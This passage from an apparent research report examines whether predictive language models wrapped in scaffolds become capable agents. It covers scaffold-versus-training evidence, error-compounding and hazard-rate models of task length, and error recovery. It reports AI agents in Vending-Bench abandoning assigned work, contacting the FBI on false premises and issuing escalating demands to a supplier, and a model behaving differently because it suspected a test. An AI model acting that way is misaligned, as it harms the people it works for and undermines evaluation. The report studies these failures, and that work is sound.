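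These results conflict less than they seem to. METR, like Vats and Golev, measured success on tasks where an agent needs little more than a command line, and every scaffold tested provided one. Starace used tasks where the choice of web tools matters, and gave the scaffolds different tools. The hundredfold and fortyfold figures concern cost, and a needlessly expensive scaffold can still complete the task.

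Gundlach and colleagues also report that scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than models did. But their calculation first removes the effect of price, which probably also removes much of the difference between models, since better models tend to cost more.

A bad scaffold can hurt performance. METR (2024) found that AutoGPT and a ready-made version of ReAct did noticeably worse than METR's own very simple loop around the same model. These studies don't show a clever scaffold making a large, consistent improvement over a competent simple one.

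Some apparent scaffold effects may be training effects. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, *T1* lists GPT-5.4 at 54.8% in a scaffold called Terminus-2 and at 77.3% in OpenAI's own Codex. The second figure comes from a public leaderboard, and the settings probably differed, since the Terminus-2 tests had explicit thinking switched off. Training may also contribute to the gap because, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, a company can train its model inside its own scaffold so that the two improve together. *LEGO-RL* (2026) trained copies of one model under three scaffolds. Every copy improved, but part of the gain was specific to the scaffold.

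### The same scaffold before and after training

*T1* gives one of the clearest before-and-after comparisons. A team at Tencent tested Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model with 122 billion parameters, in Terminus-2 at three stages: as released, after it had learned to imitate successful runs, and after further training with reinforcement learning on 15,000 command-line tasks.

| Test, all in Terminus-2 | Released model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
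|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (% solved) | 43.8 | 49.4 | 64.0 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard (% solved) | 20.0 | 28.3 | 38.0 |
| Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench (average partial credit) | 18.9 | 23.6 | 27.9 |

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, nearly three-quarters of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The trained model was also more persistent, averaging 94 turns per task compared with 41 for the released model, but this didn't always help. On six of the tasks it failed, it ran out of time after 164 to 473 turns.

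The team trained T1 for this scaffold, so some of the gain might disappear in other scaffolds. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) tested whether such gains carry over in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. They work at Surge AI, which sells training data and so has an interest in the answer. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open coding model, on 1,700 tasks in a simple loop like mini-SWE-agent. The reward was the share of requested features that passed their tests, or zero if the model broke anything that had worked before. For example, a run that delivered 3 of 12 features and broke nothing earned 0.25.

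The trained model improved on all six benchmarks tested, including two in scaffolds it had never used in training. In Terminus-2, its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 67.4% to 82.0%. In Claude Code, it completed 5 of 20 very long projects, while the original model completed one. *ReTerm* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model and likewise found improvement in all four scaffolds it tested, with gains of 13 to 16 points on its main benchmarks.

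Mehta and colleagues also read pairs of runs to see what training had changed. On DeepSWE, a test of adding features to existing software, the median failed run of the original model already passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In these failed runs, the model had typically dropped a requirement, tested only the cases its code already handled, or broken something else. The trained model avoided these mistakes on the tasks it newly solved. They conclude that it had learned "a way of finishing work" and that the original model already had most of the necessary knowledge.

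This fits the competence reply well. A predictor can learn a great deal about software and still leave most jobs 86% done. But training outside an agent loop can also help an agent. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on software repairs without an agent loop also improved a model's repairs inside one.

Whether agentic training gives a model new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable is harder to say. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, let small models attempt each question 64 times. If c of n attempts succeed, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

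1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. A question that a model answers correctly in 2 of 64 attempts has a 3% chance of success on a single try, but still counts as one the model can solve.

On 100 questions that required two searches, the second depending on the result of the first, the original model solved 77 in at least one attempt and the model trained by reinforcement learning solved 81. Zhai and colleagues describe this as a genuine expansion of ability, but the evidence is thin. The trained model gained five questions and lost one, a split that chance could easily produce. The original model's 77 may be more striking, because a scaffold that can recognise a good attempt could select the correct answer to most of the questions without further training.

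None of these experiments started with a pure predictor. Kimi K2.7 Code was already a coding agent, the starting model in *T1* already solved 43.8% of its tasks, and Zhai and colleagues began with a model tuned to follow instructions. The gains measure only an additional round of training, so they probably understate what agentic training contributes in total.

Starting from a weaker model is also harder. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B performed so poorly in Terminus-2 that it could not benefit from agentic reinforcement learning until it had imitated successful runs. Mehta and colleagues explain why this can happen with a simple pass-or-fail reward. Their method compares several attempts at the same task, and the model learns nothing if all of them fail or all succeed. This happens most of the time when the model rarely succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability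 q, the chance that eight attempts all have the same result is q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸, which is 66% at q = 0.05 and 92% at q = 0.01.

### Learning to act by imitation

In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) write that ordinary pretraining data contains almost no records of agents at work. They therefore continued training two base models on whole software projects, records of code changes and a 10% share of agent traces, which are logs of instructions, tool calls and results. They then fine-tuned the models on further examples. Without reinforcement learning, the larger model, Nemotron 3.5 Super, solved 74.3% of SWE-bench Verified.

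The traces had a larger effect than their small share of the data suggests. The team tested the smaller model in six scaffolds, after the same final fine-tuning each time. It averaged 48.1% on SWE-bench Verified without the extra training stage, 49.9% when that stage contained only software data, and 59.8% when it also contained traces from more than ten scaffolds. The traces helped most in Codex, the scaffold where the model had been weakest, raising its score from 42.1% to 61.1%.

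Training models to imitate successful runs had a similar effect in 2022. Yao and colleagues found that the ReAct loop was the worst of four prompting methods for the two smaller versions of PaLM. After fine-tuning on 3,000 successful runs, ReAct became the best method, and the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat the 62-billion-parameter model using any of the four prompting methods.

These results complicate the definition of a non-agentic model. Training on traces teaches a model to predict existing text, without rewarding it for what its outputs do. Under a literal reading of the definition, a model could therefore solve three-quarters of SWE-bench Verified and still count as non-agentic. But Singhal and colleagues took their traces from other models and filtered out unfinished runs and several kinds of bad behaviour. Selecting runs that went well indirectly rewards success, and the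 models that produced them may have had agentic training. A developer who wants a non-agentic model therefore has to decide whether to train on such traces, even after removing the reward signal.

It also means that "base model" is becoming a less reliable label, because a model released as one today may already have been trained on a million agent runs. Singhal and colleagues list several recent coding models with a training stage of this kind between pretraining and fine-tuning.

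### The missing test

The scaffolding argument is about a strong model, trained only to predict, in a good modern scaffold. Nobody appears to have published a test of that combination.

The closest available test is METR's 2024 experiment, which included the raw pretrained version of GPT-4. Its 195 tasks ranged from repairing servers to answering research questions. Raw GPT-4, running in a basic loop with a demonstration of an agent in its prompt, succeeded on 5% of them (±2 points). The version that OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30% in the same loop. METR then gave the released version better tools and added a second model that picked the best of eight proposed actions, which raised the score to 38%. This last increase was not statistically significant. The gain from OpenAI's further training was about as large as the gain from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

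That is good evidence that training mattered more than scaffolding for GPT-4, but the 5% is probably too low. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model and expected more work to improve its score. It also chose some groups of tasks because an agent built on a tuned model had succeeded on at least one of them, which favours tuned models. OpenAI's training in 2023 covered instruction following and conversation as well as tool use, so the 25-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of agentic training.

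On easier tasks, base models do better. Dutta and Hsiao (2024), in *Towards Autonomous Agents*, put small open models in a ReAct loop for ALFWorld, a text game with household chores such as cooling a pan and putting it on the counter. The prompt contained two worked examples. A model would often continue the text with a whole imaginary game, including the game's replies, so the software kept the first line and discarded the rest. These are the results for the two models that they tested in both forms:

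| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 25 of 62 tasks (40%) | 37 of 59 tasks (62%) |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 16 of 57 tasks (28%) | 14 of 54 tasks (25%) |

When the small models failed, they often repeated one useless action until they reached the 50-step limit. The much larger PaLM, also a base model, had reached 71% on this game in 2022. So a base model in a loop can act as an agent for a few dozen steps, at least in a simple world with examples to copy.

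Researchers rarely run this kind of test now. Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *APTBench*, write that testing base models on complete agent tasks is "not feasible" because these models struggle with complex instructions and exchanges of many turns. Their benchmark instead turns successful runs into separate questions. For example, a base model sees the first steps of a software repair and must identify which plan should come next. This tests premise 1, that a model can name a good next step, but the model never has to continue the task after choosing a bad one.

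Qin and colleagues also compared six base models with nearly equal scores on a standard test of general knowledge. The tuned versions of these models differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. This counts against a strong form of the scaffolding argument, on which similar predictors should make similar agents. Differences in later training are an obvious explanation, but the result isn't decisive because a knowledge test measures only part of what a predictor can do.

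PaLM, GPT-4 and Gemma all ran in loops as base models, so calling such tests "not feasible" seems too strong. It is fairer to say that they need a scaffold suited to a model that predicts text. Worked examples alone can make a large difference. In *PostTrainBench*, small base models averaged 7.5% without examples and 18.1% with them, though their official tuned versions averaged 51.1%.

A proper experiment would start from a strong model whose pretraining data contained no agent traces. The scaffold would present each task as a log to continue, fill much of a long context window with examples of complete runs, and cut off any tool results the model made up. Researchers would then repeat the tests on the same model after imitation training and again after reinforcement learning. An AI company could do this with models it has to train anyway, though filtering the traces out of the data might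 take some work.

### What a model without agentic training would lack

Premise 3, that the model and the software together act as an agent, holds for base models on short and simple tasks. On long tasks, much of current agents' competence seems to come from training them to act, through imitation, reinforcement learning or both. No one can yet quantify that share. GPT-4's result suggests that it is large, but today's base models predict far better than GPT-4 did, and some of that skill may carry over to action.

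The best guess is that a purely predictive model in an ordinary loop would be a clearly worse agent than a commercial model with the same knowledge. It would probably get many individual steps right, but then lose track of a requirement or repeat a failed action. For now, that supports the competence reply against anyone who can only send text to the model.

Someone who has the weights can also train them. Mehta and colleagues started with a model that was already an agent and trained only a small set of added weights, using 1,700 tasks and 64 specialised processors. Singhal and colleagues started with base models and used 100 billion tokens of fine-tuning data after the extra training stage. Such training takes far more than the few lines of code in the scaffolding argument, but a large company or a government could easily afford it.

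Such a model could still act aggressively even if it were a poor agent. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) used language models as agents in a simulated conflict between nations, and the agents running on raw GPT-4 were less predictable and more likely to escalate than the others. The researchers had expected this because raw GPT-4 had no safety training.

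## Compounding error: how far a looped model can get

A model that gets most steps right can still fail most long tasks, because one bad step can ruin the steps after it. The competence reply relies on this, and how much protection it offers depends on how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer. A short calculation gives a rough estimate.

### The basic formula

Suppose a task has n steps, an agent gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the task is p multiplied by itself n times:

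P(success) = pⁿ

To find the length that the agent completes with probability s, set pⁿ equal to s and take logarithms. This gives n ln(p) = ln(s), so:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

The four-turn flight booking would succeed 96% of the time at a per-step accuracy of 99%. At the same accuracy, the agent would complete a task of 69 steps only half the time. These are the lengths for other values, rounded to whole steps:

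| Per-step accuracy | 99% chance of success | 50% chance | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | less than 1 step | 7 | 44 |
| 99% | 1 | 69 | 458 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 693 | 4,603 |
| 99.99% | 100 | 6,931 | 46,049 |

The number of steps an agent can handle depends as much on the required success rate as on its accuracy per step. A travel agency that tolerates one failure in a hundred tasks could trust an agent that is 99.9% accurate per step with only ten steps, but a user who needs just one success in a hundred attempts could give it a task of 4,600 steps.

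### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, used this formula against language models in a debate at New York University in March 2023. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) cites his slides, one of which is titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model generates each token from the tokens before it, as the models in this report do. LeCun let e be the chance that any one token leads the reply away from every correct answer, so a reply of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. He accepted that training could reduce e but thought it could not remove the problem, and he predicted that nobody in their right mind would use such models five years later.

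The algebra is right, as Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, but it relies on three assumptions: the chance of an error is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025) in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*.

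Dropping the assumption that steps are independent does not by itself fix the pⁿ model. In *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, Ududec multiplies conditional probabilities instead, using the chance of getting each step right given that all the earlier ones were right. This product is exact even if the steps affect each other, but it equals pⁿ only when all the factors are the same. If the factors rise towards 1 over the task, the chance of success falls more slowly than pⁿ, and if they decline, it falls faster.

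The assumption about recovery is the least plausible one when each step is a single token. An agent that succeeds on half of its million-token runs can average only about 0.7 fatal errors per million tokens, where a fatal error is one that nothing later repairs. Models almost certainly write wrong tokens far more often than that, but a later sentence can correct an earlier one. The formula better fits larger steps, such as submitting a booking form.

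### Small gains in accuracy

LeCun's formula can also support optimism about long tasks. When p is close to 1, the 50% length is approximately 0.69/(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the length. Raising accuracy from 98% to 99% extends it from 34 steps to 69, and raising accuracy to 99.5% extends it to 138. Sinha and colleagues conclude that progress that seems to be slowing on short tests can still bring exponential growth in the length of tasks a model can finish.

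They tested execution by itself, with no planning and no outside knowledge needed. A model received a dictionary that assigned a number to each of a set of common words, then a series of words, and had to keep a running total of their numbers. With one word per turn and no written working, the best of seven open models, Qwen3-32B, was almost perfect on the first turn. Within 15 turns, fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors. By the formula, that corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95% per step, so accuracy must have dropped during the runs. (Models that see their own mistakes tend to make more of them.)

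Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words leading models of 2025 could add up in a single call, with written working, while getting at least 80% of the totals right. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If accuracy was the same at every step, Gemini was right on 99.8% of steps and GPT-5 on 99.99%. A difference of less than 0.2 percentage points would then account for an 18-fold difference in how many words they could add up.

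Real tasks are less clearly defined than sums. An agent may have thousands of possible actions, several of which could be correct, and it is often unclear where one step ends and the next begins.

### A half-life for agents

METR's data avoid the problem of counting steps by measuring a task's length in human working time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, analysed these data with the methods statisticians use to study how long patients or machine parts survive. The central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. If it is constant, the chance of completing a task of length t is:

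P(success) = 2^(−t/T)

T is the agent's 50% time horizon. The formula is pⁿ again, with minutes instead of steps. T works like a half-life, since each additional stretch of length T halves the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord used this to explain why an agent that can manage an eight-hour task can't necessarily manage a sixteen-hour one by doing two eight-hour tasks in a row.

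The curve fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two, though Ord had not compared them formally. He found it suggestive that such a simple model worked. The fit would make sense if long tasks consist of many subtasks, where failing any one means failing the whole task, and if agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

The formula also gives horizons for higher success rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. A constant hazard rate implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15 minutes, and a 99% horizon of 51 seconds. METR had found that horizons doubled every seven months, so Ord calculated that the 99% horizon would reach a given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss,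 2026) gives a doubling time of four months for newer data, which would shorten the delay to about two years.

In the web version of the essay, Ord adds that cutting the hazard rate at every stage by some factor lengthens all of an agent's horizons by the same factor, even if the hazard rate is not constant. METR's 50% and 80% horizons had been doubling at nearly the same speed, which suggests that newer agents were less likely to fail at every stage of a task.

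Human results did not fit the constant-hazard curve. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so the curve implies about 6% at 12 hours, but they actually succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at fixing their earlier mistakes, or that the mismatch might arise simply because the human results combined people of different ability.

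### A falling hazard rate

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rate change during a task. With T as the 50% horizon, it is:

P(success) = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

The number k sets the curve's shape. If k is 1, the hazard rate is constant. If k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. If k is above 1, the rate rises, as it does for a machine part that wears out. Hamilton found that k was between about 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people.

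Ord accepted the result in February, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He changed his mind because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well as one without it.

The choice of k makes a large difference away from the 50% horizon:

| Task length | k = 1 | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
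|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of T | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| T | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times T | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 16 times T | less than 0.01% | 3% | 14% |

For an agent with a ten-hour horizon, the bottom row is a task of 160 hours, or four working weeks. Success there is practically impossible with a constant hazard rate, but a shape parameter k of 0.6 gives one success in about 40 attempts. On a one-hour task, however, the agent with the constant hazard rate is the most reliable. A low k is therefore bad for a company that needs dependable work on short tasks, but useful to anyone who can tolerate many failures for one success on a very long task.

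The curve is hard to believe at its extremes. For the same ten-hour horizon, it gives a 99% horizon of about nine minutes at k = 1, 31 seconds at k = 0.6 and 0.4 seconds at k = 0.37. A person who succeeds at ten-hour skilled tasks half the time can surely do more than half a second of such work reliably. The human figure of 0.37 probably partly reflects the mixture of people and tasks in the data.

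### Why the falling rate may be an illusion

Mixing easy and hard tasks can make the hazard rate seem to fall even when it is constant within each task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 320 minutes on easy tasks and 20 minutes on hard ones, and tasks are split evenly between the two. The agent succeeds on about half of the tasks that take an hour. On four-hour tasks, it completes 59% of the easy ones and almost none of the hard ones, or 30% overall. That is close to the 31% in the table for k = 0.37, even though the agent's hazard rate never falls during a task.

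Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (November 2026) proves that the problem is general. If tasks differ in difficulty, a Weibull fit gives only a lower bound on the shape parameter within a task, so a fitted value of 0.6 is compatible with a within-task hazard rate that falls, stays constant or rises.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that in 83% of cases, an agent's attempts at the same task either all succeeded or all failed. They would have expected about 60% if only the task's length mattered. If failures were accidents that could happen at any minute, an agent would often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Much of what looks like bad luck on long tasks is therefore a lack of some particular skill that the task requires, and running the same loop again is unlikely to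 supply it.

Zhao used this agreement between attempts to estimate the shape within tasks and found no evidence of a falling hazard rate. For several leading models, the rate even appeared to rise. In METR's newer data, however, that finding disappeared when Zhao included only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. An anonymous paper that Zhao cites, now under conference review, also found shapes above 1 after correcting for differences between tasks.

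These estimates also assume that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption on chains of arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next. The open model Qwen3-8B attempted chains of 24 steps and chains of 48 steps that began with the same 24. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs on the short chains, but in only 573 of 800 on the long ones. By the basic formula, its average accuracy per step fell from 99.4% to 98.6%, which would shorten the 50% length from about 121 steps to about 50.

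Most of the drop seems to have come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens. A second open model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop on chains of 48 and 96 steps, and the longer lists accounted for about half of it. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of a chain as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate result, its error rate returned to that of a short chain. A scaffold could do the same by dividing up long tasks, but only if it could check the intermediate results.

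This test used small models doing sums, not agents using tools, but it shows that p can depend on n. When it does, no single accuracy figure describes a model's performance at every length. The newer work also removes the main evidence that agents become more reliable as a task goes on, though it is still unclear whether they become less reliable.

### Limits of the data

Human time in METR's data reflects both length and difficulty, because tasks that take people longer often need more expertise. An agent that fails a ten-hour task may have slipped on one of many easy steps, or it may have met a step it couldn't do. Nguyen and Fithian directly estimated how hard each task is for AI and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. This fits poorly with a constant hazard rate, under which an agent with a 10-minute half-life would succeed on 87% of 2-minute tasks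 but only 13% of 30-minute ones.

The task lengths are uncertain too. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of them are experts' estimates rather than times measured from people doing the task. In a March research note, METR (2026) estimated that most of these estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a two-hour task could still be listed as eight hours. The suite has only about 230 tasks, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR now describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

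METR usually fits a logistic curve, which also falls from near 100% to near zero as tasks get longer but has different tails. The March note compared it with eleven alternatives, including the Weibull curve, by how well each predicted results it had not been fitted to. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best, but the Weibull curve and most other logistic versions came close. For Claude Opus 4.6, reasonable modeling choices changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5.

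METR also tried replacing every result on tasks under 15 minutes with a success. This lowered Opus 4.6's estimated horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, which raised the estimate for long tasks.

The problem is worst at the reliability that much real work demands. According to Ord, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long as the logistic curve does, and the data don't show which is right. Moss similarly found that four reasonable statistical models fitted METR's past results equally well but gave very different forecasts.

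### A limit that can move

The basic formula leaves out recovery, but it is easy to add. Suppose the agent or its scaffold catches and repairs a fraction r of all mistakes before they do lasting damage. The chance of a fatal error at each step is then (1 − p)(1 − r), and when this is small:

n ≈ ln(1/s) / ((1 − p)(1 − r))

At 99% accuracy per step, repairing 90% of mistakes raises the task length at which the model succeeds half the time from 69 steps to about 693. Raising accuracy to 99.9% has the same effect, so a builder can work on whichever is easier.

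Miranda suggests a model in which an agent can recover from an error at any later step. At each step, an agent that is on track goes off track with probability e, and one that is off track returns with probability r. Over a long run, the chance of being on track settles at r/(e + r), which is about 91% if e is 1% and r is 10%. Because this chance does not shrink towards zero as steps are added, LeCun's conclusion does not follow.

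That holds only if every mistake can still be fixed later. An agent drafting a travel plan can correct a wrong date until it books, but once it has bought a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day, it can't get the money back. Each irreversible action in a task carries some chance of a fatal error, and the original formula applies to those errors. Many harmful plans probably include irreversible actions, such as a break-in attempt that can alert the victim if it fails.

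The competence reply is therefore right that, at a given accuracy and recovery rate, success becomes unlikely beyond some number of steps if each step carries some risk of a fatal error. But that limit is not fixed, because a better model can raise p and a better scaffold can raise r, and it is very sensitive to both. By the formula, a predictor with 99% accuracy would complete 0.7% of 500-step tasks, and a version with 99.9% accuracy would complete 61%. A developer who sees the first version fail nearly every task might conclude that it is too clumsy to be dangerous, even though a small gain in accuracy would let it complete most of them.

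## Error recovery: by the model and by the scaffold

An agent can finish much longer tasks if most of its mistakes are fixed. Ordinary software can fix some of them, and fixing the rest depends on the model.

### What a recovery involves

Suppose the booking agent buys a ticket to Lisbon for 12 June instead of 12 May. To recover, the system has to notice that something is wrong, find the step that caused it, undo the effects and choose another way to reach the goal.

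Software detects the errors that somebody has written a check for, such as a failed command, a time-out or a price above the limit. The airline's website accepted the June booking, so no error message appears. Unless the programmer wrote a check that compares the ticket's date with the customer's request, the model has to spot the wrong month in the confirmation.

Finding the cause can be harder. The wrong month might come from the booking call, the earlier search or a summary written forty turns ago, and if it came from the summary, a second booking will repeat the mistake. Software can help if it has saved the state after every step and has a test that distinguishes good states from bad ones. It tests the state halfway through, then halfway through the part that must contain the fault, and so on. A thousand steps take about ten tests. Programmers use this method to find the change that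 broke a program. Without such a test, the model has to work out the cause from the record.

Undoing mistakes is the part of error recovery that software does best. It can restore files from a saved copy or reverse a database change without the model's help, and it can cancel a plane ticket if the airline allows cancellations. A programmer can partly automate the last step, choosing another approach, by listing fallbacks in advance, such as trying again or switching to another supplier. The model has to come up with anything beyond that list.

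Models asked to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback do not reliably improve it and sometimes make it worse, according to Chen and colleagues' survey of long-running agents. The survey describes a 2025 comparison of three models in which GPT-3.5 answered 66% of questions correctly and fixed 26.8% of its errors unaided, while the strongest model answered 94% correctly but fixed only 16.7% of its errors. One proposed explanation for the strongest model's lower correction rate is that the few errors a strong model still makes are deep ones. This seems plausible, but three models are not much evidence for a trend. How often a model detected its errors did not predict how often it fixed them. Feedback from outside the model, such as a failed test or an error message, helps more than asking a model to correct itself unaided.

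### How past errors cause new ones

In Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task, where each word stood for a number to add, models became less accurate as the run went on. The cause was either the growing length of the context or the models' own mistakes in it.

To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers with answers that contained a chosen share of mistakes, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They did not penalize the model for inheriting a wrong total. If the previous total was 50 when it should have been 47, and the next word was worth 12, then 62 counted as correct.

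Both explanations were right. Even with a history free of mistakes, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced it. Accuracy fell further as the share of mistakes in the history rose, an effect the team calls self-conditioning. Larger models largely overcame the effect of length. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was clean, but they still got worse as the share of mistakes rose. The likely cause is the pattern-matching that Arike and colleagues proposed as an explanation for goal drift, since another wrong sum is a probable continuation of a page of wrong sums.

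When Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer in thinking mode, their earlier mistakes did not make them less accurate. At turn 100, they were as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons: reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the answer right rather than to continue the pattern, or it may help that the software removes the reasoning of earlier turns from the context. Prompting an ordinary model to write out its working did not remove the effect of earlier mistakes, and prompting it to check its answers did not remove it completely.

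Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one call. Without writing out its working, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add up the values of four words. R1, the reasoning model built on it, managed more than 100, and Grok 4 managed 384.

This matters for non-agentic models because a model can be trained to reason with rewards for correct answers to sums and puzzles, not for effects on the world, and could still count as non-agentic under the definition used here. A scaffold can also partly substitute for this training, since removing old turns from the context reduced self-conditioning in models that did not reason. This is simple for a running sum, where the software only has to carry forward the current total, but in most real tasks somebody has to decide which parts of the history are mistakes.

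All these figures are from 2025. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning beyond arithmetic, in agents doing household tasks in a text game, shopping online and answering research questions. In the trading simulation, newer models had mixed results when they inherited a bad history. Simulated businesses provide evidence over much longer runs.

### Businesses that fell apart

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) put models in charge of a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, found suppliers through web search, ordered by email and set prices. A sub-agent played the worker who stocked the machine. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

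The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged $2,218 in cash and stock at the end of its runs. The one person who tried the task spent five hours on it and ended with $844. But Sonnet's worst run ended with $476, and one of its runs had no sales. Every model had runs that went off course, and few of these recovered.

Most failures began in the same way. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent told the worker to stock the machine. The goods had not arrived yet, so the worker reported an error. The agent only had to wait a few hours. The software had already noticed the problem and there was nothing to undo, but the agents misjudged the cause and then acted on their mistake:

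- Claude 3.5 Sonnet searched for a support team that did not exist and announced that the business had closed. When the daily fee continued, it reported a "cyber financial crime" to the FBI. It answered later reminders to continue by insisting that the business was dead.
- Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money, although the goods had arrived after its only check. Its deadlines shrank from thirty days to one second, and its demands grew to more than 30,000 dollars.
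- o3-mini began to describe its tool calls in ordinary sentences instead of writing them in the required format. It made no working call for about 1,300 messages.

A better scaffold might have prevented some of these failures. When o3-mini wrote sentences instead of tool calls, the software sent a general reminder to use its tools. A message giving the required format might have been enough to correct it. A rule that blocked stocking until the delivery notice arrived would have removed the most common trigger, but a programmer would probably think of it only after watching agents fail.

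Recovery can depend on the model noticing a single detail. In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure and stopped working. More than 800 messages later, while writing a story about its own despair, it noticed the date on an old email, worked out that the products had arrived after it tried to stock them, and started selling again.

A full context window does not explain the breakdowns. Each agent's context window held the last 30,000 tokens of its history. Sonnet's sales stopped on average 51 days after the window had filled, while Haiku's stopped 24 days before. GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory. Self-conditioning could explain this, since a larger memory keeps more of an agent's own confused messages in context, but Backlund and Petersson did not test for it.

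*Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, the company Backlund and Petersson founded, is a harder version of Vending-Bench. It lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries, suppliers that go out of business and customers who demand refunds. Agents are scored on cash alone. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515 over five runs. According to Andon Labs, the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of getting worse. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored lower than the older Opus 5.

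The best current agents no longer break down over a run of 3,000 to 6,000 messages, even when suppliers and deliveries fail, but they still earn far less than they could. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times Astra's result.

It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from better recovery. The new version has better tools for notes and reminders and a clearer statement of the goal, so the scaffold may account for some of the improvement. The final balance also doesn't show how many mistakes an agent made or repaired. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark with vending machines at several sites, makes the general point that final outcomes reveal little about why an agent succeeds or fails.

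A strong model can also misjudge the causes of problems because it suspects a test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only 12th. The model remembered the original Vending-Bench paper and suspected that it was being tested. When a supplier closed, it assumed a set-up, and it treated customer complaints as exam questions. It was partly right, because the designers had programmed such events, but it also ordered too little to get wholesale prices and bargained weakly.

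### Voting on every step

A scaffold can also correct mistakes that the model never notices. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) showed this with a system called MAKER and the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player has to move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. Leading models that wrote out a whole solution themselves had started to fail beyond five or six disks.

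MAKER never asks a model for more than one move. For each move, it works as follows:

1. The software starts several new calls. Each prompt contains the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, but no other history.
2. Each reply gives the next move and the position that results from it, in a fixed format.
3. The software throws away any reply that breaks the format or runs past 750 tokens.
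4. It counts identical replies as votes and requests more until one answer leads every other by k votes.
5. It accepts the winning move and passes the new position to the next set of calls.

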